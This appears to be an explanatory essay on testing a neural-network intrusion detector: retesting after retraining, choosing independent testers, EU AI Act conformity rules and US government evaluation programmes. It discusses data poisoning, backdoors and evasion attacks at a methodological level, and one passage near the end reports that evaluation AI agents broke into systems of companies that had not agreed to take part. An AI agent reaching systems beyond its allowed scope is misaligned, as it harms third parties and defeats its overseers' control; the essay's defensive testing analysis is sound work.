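Some risks remain even if the new detector passes every test. The company can run the old and new detectors side by side for the first few weeks and have analysts examine the connections that the two classify differently. It should also keep the old detector ready to take over and decide in advance what results would make the company switch back. These precautions limit the harm from a mistake, so the company needs less evidence for a trial release than for permanently removing the old detector.

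### What forces a retest

A change to the system can invalidate earlier results. Common Criteria's *Assurance Continuity* (2021) sets out how a developer uses an impact analysis report to describe the effects of a change to a certified product. JIL's *Assurance Continuity Practical Cases for Smart Cards and similar devices* distinguishes minor changes, after which the existing certificate can be maintained, from major ones, which require a new evaluation. A patch or a new feature could be either, depending on its effects.

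Weekly retraining makes this distinction difficult for the company. Each retraining changes all the weights, but the company can't repeat weeks of adaptive attacks every time. It can instead replay its saved attacks automatically on each new model and check for false alarms on recent traffic. If the results are clearly worse than those of the version it first approved, it should hold back the new model and investigate.

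Replaying old attacks will miss new weaknesses, so the company also needs to repeat the full attacks at set intervals, perhaps every six months. Even a detector that hasn't changed can need new tests. JIL notes that maintenance considers only the effects of changes to the product, and that only a new evaluation covers attack methods discovered since the original certificate.

Other changes require repeating different parts of the plan. A new data source may let different people insert records, so the company must recalculate the largest realistic dose before it repeats the poisoning test. Compression requires new attacks on the compressed model, adapted to any gradient masking that the rounding causes. A new architecture requires repeating the whole plan, but the company should first add or remove claims to match what the new design stores, routes and shares.

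## Who should carry out the tests

The company has a test plan for its new intrusion detector and a list of results that would block release, but it still has to decide who will run the tests. Most of the evidence will be failed attacks, so the company needs a skilled tester whose account it can believe.

### Five candidates

The entries in this table are judgements about a typical case. A particular tester may be much better or worse.

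| Tester | Independence | Access to weights and data | Skill with a new design | Secrecy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Low | Full | High from the start | Nothing leaves the building | Lowest for each test |
| Buyer's own team | High towards the supplier, lower towards its own managers | Whatever the contract allows | Low, but it knows the network | Good | Moderate, and every buyer pays again |
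| Accredited laboratory | Moderate if the developer pays | By agreement | Low until it has tested similar models | Depends on the contract | High, but buyers can share it |
| Government institute | High towards developers, lower towards politicians | By agreement, including classified data | Varies, with a small staff | Strong, so buyers may learn little | Low for the buyer, but capacity is scarce |
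| Outside researchers | High | Often only open models | Excellent in some cases | Weak, because they publish | Low but unpredictable |

The developer is the only party that can easily run every test on the model itself. Measuring resistance to poisoned data, for example, requires the training code, the clean data and enough computing power to train dozens of models, and outsiders rarely get all three. The developer also knows which earlier versions failed and why. But it wants people to adopt the model, which gives it a reason to stop testing too early.

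The buyer has a better reason than the supplier to look for weaknesses, since it suffers the break-ins. It can also attack the whole deployed system, because the capture software, the alarm threshold and the analysts are all on its premises. However, its security team may be good at investigating break-ins but never have attacked a neural network. The team is also not independent of its own managers, one of whom chose the new detector, even though it is independent of the supplier.

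An accredited laboratory is a testing company that an official body has checked and approved. Its main advantage is that buyers can share the work. Suppose 50 companies buy the same trained detector and a full test takes 600 hours. If each company runs its own test, they spend 30,000 hours in total. If a laboratory tests the detector once and each company spends 50 hours on its own network, the total is 3,100 hours. The saving is smaller when each company trains its own weights, because findings about one set of weights may not apply to another.

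Outside researchers have the right incentive because they build their reputations by breaking systems. But they choose their own targets, and few would choose a detector that only one company uses. Even a large public programme can struggle to attract them. TrojAI, the US intelligence programme on hidden backdoors, released its datasets and ran a public leaderboard partly to draw them in, but Reese and colleagues write that they had hoped for more engagement.

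### The argument for independent testing

Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations have a dedicated "AI Red Team" or a certification body test models before deployment in critical systems. These are quite different arrangements. A red team may work for the organisation that wants to deploy the model, while a certification body should work for neither the buyer nor the seller. The argument for going outside has five steps:

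1. A developer gains from a good result and also decides how hard its own testers try.
2. A failed attack doesn't reveal whether the model was strong or the attack was weak.
3. A developer's failed attacks are therefore weak evidence for anyone else who relies on the model.
4. A skilled tester who has access to the model and gains nothing from a pass can supply better evidence.
5. Where a failure would do serious harm, the better evidence is worth its cost.

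If all five hold, someone independent of the developer should attack such models before deployment.

Published research supports the third step. Croce and Hein, Tramèr and colleagues, and Nasr and colleagues each retested other people's defences and found most of them weaker than their designers had reported. Many of these defences were research projects, so people evidently overrate their own work even when they have no product to sell.

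The fourth step has less support than it seems to. The people who ran those retests were independent of the designers, but they were also among the most experienced attackers in the field. The retests show that a skilled second attacker finds a lot that the designers missed, but not that this attacker must come from another organisation. A fairer experiment would give the same model and the same amount of time to two equally skilled teams, one inside the developer's company and one outside.

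Whether the second team searches differently from the first matters at least as much. Suppose each team has a 60 percent chance of finding a given weakness. If their searches are independent, both will miss it 16 percent of the time. If the second team only repeats the first team's standard attacks, both will miss it 40 percent of the time, because the second test will find nothing the first did not.

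A tester's independence matters much less when an attack succeeds than when none is found, because others can easily check a successful attack. The money for outside testers should therefore go to checking claims that rest on testers not finding an attack.

### Whether outsiders know enough about a new design

When a new architecture appears, its designers understand it better than anyone else, and a testing laboratory may have no attacks suited to it. In TrojAI, for example, one team's backdoor detectors were much less accurate on some architectures than on others. A laboratory using tools designed for the previous architecture could pass a vulnerable model without realizing it.

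Outside testers may know less than the designers about how an architecture works, but they can still discover how it fails. Le Mercier and colleagues discovered hidden-state poisoning in Mamba, and Hayes and colleagues showed how one user of Mixtral can affect another. Neither group had built the model it tested, but both could study the design and weights because the models were open.

These two cases suggest that outsiders can catch up if the developer gives them enough to work with. Two cases can't establish a rule, though, especially since a developer that finds and fixes a weakness privately has no reason to publish it. For the company's detector, outsiders would need the weights, the training code, a reason for each unusual component, a log of every attack already tried, and an engineer who can answer questions.

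Testers who read the log first may search where the developer searched. To avoid this, they could spend the first week with only the design and the weights, list possible failures themselves, and then read the log.

A buyer can also test the laboratory by having someone train 20 small models of the new architecture, plant a different weakness in each, and ask the laboratory to find them. A laboratory that finds all 20 probably misses fewer than about 14 percent of weaknesses of that kind (at 95 percent confidence, since 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). TrojAI used much the same method to score its detectors. The planted weaknesses must suit the new design and be new to the laboratory, or the exercise only measures its skill with old problems.

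### Who pays the laboratory

A laboratory that fails many clients may lose them to a more lenient one, even if nobody at either laboratory is dishonest. A developer can also try several laboratories and report only the best result. If an inadequate detector has a 20 percent chance of passing at any one laboratory, a developer who tries five will get at least one pass about 67 percent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵).

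Several measures can discourage a laboratory from being lenient with a developer. The developer can register every evaluation publicly before it starts, so that even an abandoned one stays on record. The buyers can pay for the tests from a common fund, or an authority can assign the laboratory. The laboratory can collect its whole fee at the start, so that it loses nothing by reporting a failure. None of these measures prevents a laboratory from hoping for repeat business, but together they make leniency less profitable and easier to notice.

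Another option is to use testers that don't depend on developers for funding. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the US defence department use federally funded research centres to check government assessments of advanced models. These centres don't rely on developers' money because agreements with their sponsors restrict their outside work. They already have secure buildings and technical staff. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

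The proposal concerns tests of what a model can do to others, not attacks on the model. But at least one of the centres it names, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, has relevant experience because it supplied one of TrojAI's test teams. TrojAI kept its test teams separate from the teams that built the detectors, so that no team evaluated its own detectors.

### Access to weights and data

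An outside tester needs much of what a thief would want to steal. A thief who has the detector's weights can develop an attack in private and use it once it works. The training data would reveal the company's internal traffic. The tester's report may be the most dangerous item to lose, since it lists attacks that succeeded.

The company can reduce the risk by keeping the model on its own machines. Testers submit attack programs, which run alongside the model on a computer without a network connection, and receive only the results. TrojAI protected its hidden test models in a similar way. This works well for attacks that run automatically, but badly for adaptive attacks, in which a person uses each result to decide what to try next. For adaptive attacks, the testers should work on the company's machines at its premises.

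A company that hosts the test could cheat, for instance by replacing the model halfway through or by training it against the attacks it observes. Testers can record a cryptographic hash of the weights file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the deployed file has the same hash, it is the model they tested. Testers can also hold back some attacks until the final day.

Restricting testers' access is safer, but it makes a clean result weaker evidence of security. A tester who can only send inputs and see alarms has tested only what an intruder with the same access could do. The test report should state what access the testers had in each test, and the company shouldn't treat a black-box pass as evidence that the system is secure against an intruder who has stolen the weights.

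### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes its main testing duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. An intrusion detector on an office network probably isn't one of them, but a system that recognises faces at a distance is. Article 15 of the Act, which the European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces in full, requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a high-risk system's life. Where appropriate, the supplier has to take measures against:

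- data poisoning, which manipulates the training data;
- model poisoning, which manipulates pretrained components used in training;
- adversarial examples, also called model evasion;
- confidentiality attacks;
- model flaws.

The list is good, but Article 15 prescribes no test for anything on it. It requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and it sets no figure for an "appropriate" level. One supplier might report robust accuracy under adaptive attacks, while another might test with random noise added to a few hundred photographs. The article alone doesn't establish whether the second supplier has done enough.

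Nolte and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in these provisions and want future standards to bring the legal terms closer to machine learning research. One difficult term is "robustness". Nolte and colleagues separate output changes caused by an attacker from those with natural causes, such as new data that differs from the training data. For example, a face recognition system that works well in fog may still be easy for an attacker to fool.

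Before selling a high-risk system, the supplier has to show that it meets the requirements, a procedure called conformity assessment. In some cases the supplier can do this alone. In others it needs a notified body, an organisation that national authorities have designated for the purpose. The rules are in Article 43, set out in the European Commission's *Article 43*:

| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it |
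|---|---|
| Biometric system that fully follows harmonised standards | The supplier or a notified body, as the supplier prefers |
| Biometric system for which no standard or common specification exists, or whose supplier followed only part of the standard | A notified body |
| The other types listed in Annex III of the Act (points 2 to 8) | The supplier |
| Products that certain older EU product laws also cover | Whoever the product law requires |

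Where the Act requires a notified body, the supplier can usually choose which one, so it could in principle look for a lenient one. The exception is systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities or for EU institutions, for which a public authority acts as the notified body. The procedure covers the supplier's quality management and technical documents, so a buyer should ask whether anyone outside the supplier attacked the model.

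A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that suppliers can follow to show they comply with the law. The standards for the AI Act are late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives this delay as one reason for postponing the duties for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, which include biometrics, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by older product laws. The regulation also directs the Commission to request the necessary standards "without undue delay".

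If there is still no standard or common specification for biometric systems in December 2027, suppliers can't assess their own systems and will all need a notified body to do it. Independent assessment would then be more common than the Act's drafters planned, but the assessors would have no agreed test to apply.

### How EU law treats a change of architecture

The Omnibus regulation adds a list of codes that determine which systems a notified body may assess. The technology codes depend mostly on the data that a system processes, such as text, images and video, or signals and audio. Generative AI has its own code, and another covers emerging technologies that fit nowhere else. No code refers to a neural network architecture, so a body with the code for images could assess both convolutional networks and state space models without showing that it knows how to attack either. The Commission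 can add codes as the technology changes, but a code for every new design would soon become unmanageable. Checking how a body prepares for an unfamiliar design would make more sense.

Article 43 of the Act does at least require a new conformity assessment when a system is substantially modified. For systems that keep learning, changes that the supplier planned and documented in advance don't count as substantial, so planned weekly retraining could continue without a new assessment. Replacing a convolutional network with a vision transformer would presumably be substantial.

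Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A supplier could therefore avoid the assessment by keeping an old and weak design, which a security rule should discourage.

A supplier of a high-risk system and the companies that provide its components must agree in writing on the information and technical access the supplier needs to comply. The European Union has now made failure to make such an agreement punishable by a fine. The duty doesn't apply to most free and open-source components. The rule gives an ordinary buyer, such as the company with the intrusion detector, no right to access, so the buyer has to negotiate it in the contract.

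The Omnibus regulation also offers a second route to compliance. A system that meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general security law for digital products, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. This avoids assessing the same product twice. But some suppliers will then show resistance to poisoning and evasion under a law that is not specific to AI, so the quality of the assessment will depend heavily on whether the assessors know how to attack a neural network.

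### What US government testers cover

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, is the US government's main contact for testing commercial AI. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and it can run tests in classified settings. A government institute can evidently get deep access to models through voluntary agreements.

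These evaluations focus on capabilities and risks that matter for national security, mainly whether a model could help someone carry out an attack. Removing the safeguards makes sense for that purpose, but the tests then can't measure how well the safeguards resist a jailbreak. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions the centre's experience of testing frontier models "and their safeguards", so it does some work on that as well. The May announcement lists no tests for poisoned data, backdoors or evasion. The 40 evaluations therefore provide some evidence about misuse of large language models but very little about whether an intruder could fool a detector.

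The voluntary framework that the White House completed in August has an even narrower purpose. Its tests measure the offensive cyber capabilities of frontier models before release, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that officials had not disclosed the document, the metrics or the start date. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the document as of 10 September.

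Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers could train their models to do well on a published test. But the executive order behind the framework also lets the director of the National Security Agency both set the classified standard and decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists argues that no outsider can then catch errors. An institute can keep its test questions secret and still publish its method, the access it had and the hours it spent testing.

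NIST's newer testing platform may be more useful as a model for security tests. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes it as a programme that grades performance in selected areas on exclusive data, and ExecutiveGov adds that the data are sequestered, so developers can't train on them. The platform tests performance, not resistance to attack, but the same arrangement would suit a collection of hidden adversarial inputs or backdoored models. Adaptive attacks would still need people.

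The capacity and independence of CAISSI, formerly CAISI, are both in doubt. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians could change or suppress findings, while others think the closer link could bring the centre more prominence and money.

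The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If one thorough evaluation cost $250,000, the whole budget would pay for 40 a year. Even with a much larger budget, the centre couldn't test every malware detector and face recognition system on the market.

Private audits are the other part of current US policy. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that in December they set themselves two deadlines. By 31 December 2026 they are to have a team of their own and an auditor from outside checking the safety of their models, and by 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards. The internal controls are meant to keep models from getting into other systems unexpectedly, which is worthwhile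 but has little to do with an attacker who wants the model to make a mistake.

An auditor hired by the developer has the same problem as a laboratory paid by the developer. The Associated Press notes that AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. A buyer who reads that a model passed an audit should find out who set the audit's scope and whether the auditor could publish a bad result.

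### Precedents from older kinds of testing

A security test has to keep some of its attacks hidden and replace them regularly. If every attack were published, developers could train against the list, and attackers would look for weaknesses it didn't cover. Car crash tests, a popular comparison, don't need this secrecy. As the Associated Press describes them, a US government agency runs cars into walls, shares the data with the public and prescribes national safety standards. A manufacturer can know every detail of the test in advance, and a car that passes is still safer in a real collision, because real collisions aren't aimed at the car's weakest side.

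Common Criteria is a closer match because its evaluators imitate attackers. A licensed laboratory evaluates the product, and a national certification body reviews the laboratory's work, which limits how lenient the laboratory can be.

Certification has a mixed record, because buyers can easily overestimate what a certificate guarantees and new attack methods can make it out of date. People will discover new attacks on a young architecture much faster than on a smart card, so a certificate for a neural network should probably expire after a year or two.

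Biometric testing lets buyers compare products, which single certificates do not. NIST's evaluation of face algorithms, for example, showed how competing products did against the same attacks. Most of the work goes into building the test, so adding another algorithm takes relatively little effort. Comparative testing suits widespread uses, such as malware detection, where many suppliers sell products for the same job. It suits the company's detector less well, because nobody else trains on the company's traffic.

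Nobody has long experience of testing a new architecture, so a laboratory's accreditation should depend on a practical examination in which it has to find planted weaknesses. The examination should be repeated whenever the laboratory takes on a substantially new design. A review of its paperwork and staff qualifications would not show whether it can find weaknesses in a state space model.

### Harm from the tests themselves

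In 2026, several evaluations meant to measure AI agents' ability to carry out attacks led to real attacks, in which the agents reached the systems of companies that had not agreed to take part. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA later issued ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents during training and evaluation. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. One is to confirm that the agents are contained before letting them resume work.

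The company's detector only produces a score, so it can't break into anything, but the tools that test it might. If the testers use an AI agent to search for traffic that evades the detector, the agent needs the same containment as any other agent that can attack computers. Real intrusion traffic can also damage a live network, so the first attacks should run on an isolated copy.

The company's plan involves 59 training runs on poisoned data. If someone deploys one of the resulting models by mistake, or mixes the poisoned records into next week's training data, the poisoning will affect the company's real system. The testers should store the poisoned data and models separately, label every file and delete what they no longer need.

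Someone other than the testers should approve the plan, know how to stop a test and check that the testers have cleaned up afterwards. This applies to outside laboratories and government institutes as much as to developers, because independent testers can also be careless.

### A proposed division of labour

No single candidate does well on every criterion, so it makes sense to divide the work. The table below shows a proposed division, not current practice. "Ordinary stakes" means a failure mostly harms the operator, who can recover from it. "High stakes" means a failure could injure people, wrongly deny them something important or compromise many organisations at once. Military recognition systems are high stakes.

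| Stage | Ordinary stakes | Added when the stakes are high |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The designer documents what the architecture stores, routes and shares, and attacks small trial models | Outside researchers attack the trial models and receive payment for each new kind of failure |
| Training | Whoever trains the model runs the poisoning tests and keeps a log | An independent tester chooses the triggers, doses and seeds, and repeats some of the runs |
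| Release | A skilled team from outside the project attacks the finished model with full access | An accredited laboratory or government institute attacks it too, with some hidden tests, and publishes its effort and access |
| Use | The buyer tests the whole system and replays saved attacks after each change | The laboratory repeats its attacks at set intervals, and a government institute collects reports of failures |

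Whoever controls a stage should do its routine testing, because they have the access and can test at the lowest cost. Independent testers should concentrate on claims whose evidence is that attacks failed, because independent confirmation adds the most there. Government institutes should take the cases that need classified data and hold the hidden test sets, because laboratories and developers can't be trusted not to look at them.

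High-stakes testing will sometimes be slow and expensive, and suppliers will delay good designs because of it. An operator can reduce the delay by starting the outside tests on trial models during the design stage, when changes are still easy to make. It can also keep the old system running in the meantime, unless intruders are already getting past it.

The stakes are ordinary for the company's intrusion detector. The supplier documents the state space design, and the company trains the model and runs the poisoning tests. Its incident response team, which had no part in choosing the detector, attacks the whole system on an isolated copy of the network. The company hires two outside specialists to test for evasion and hidden-state poisoning because its own staff are unlikely to have the skills.

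Two specialists each get 40 hours to learn the design and 80 hours to attack it, for a total of 240 hours. At $200 an hour, the work costs $48,000. If a successful intrusion costs the company at least $20,000, the test pays for itself if it prevents three. Ten companies that use the same design could split the cost of learning it and attacking the design itself, but each would still have to try the successful attacks on its own weights.
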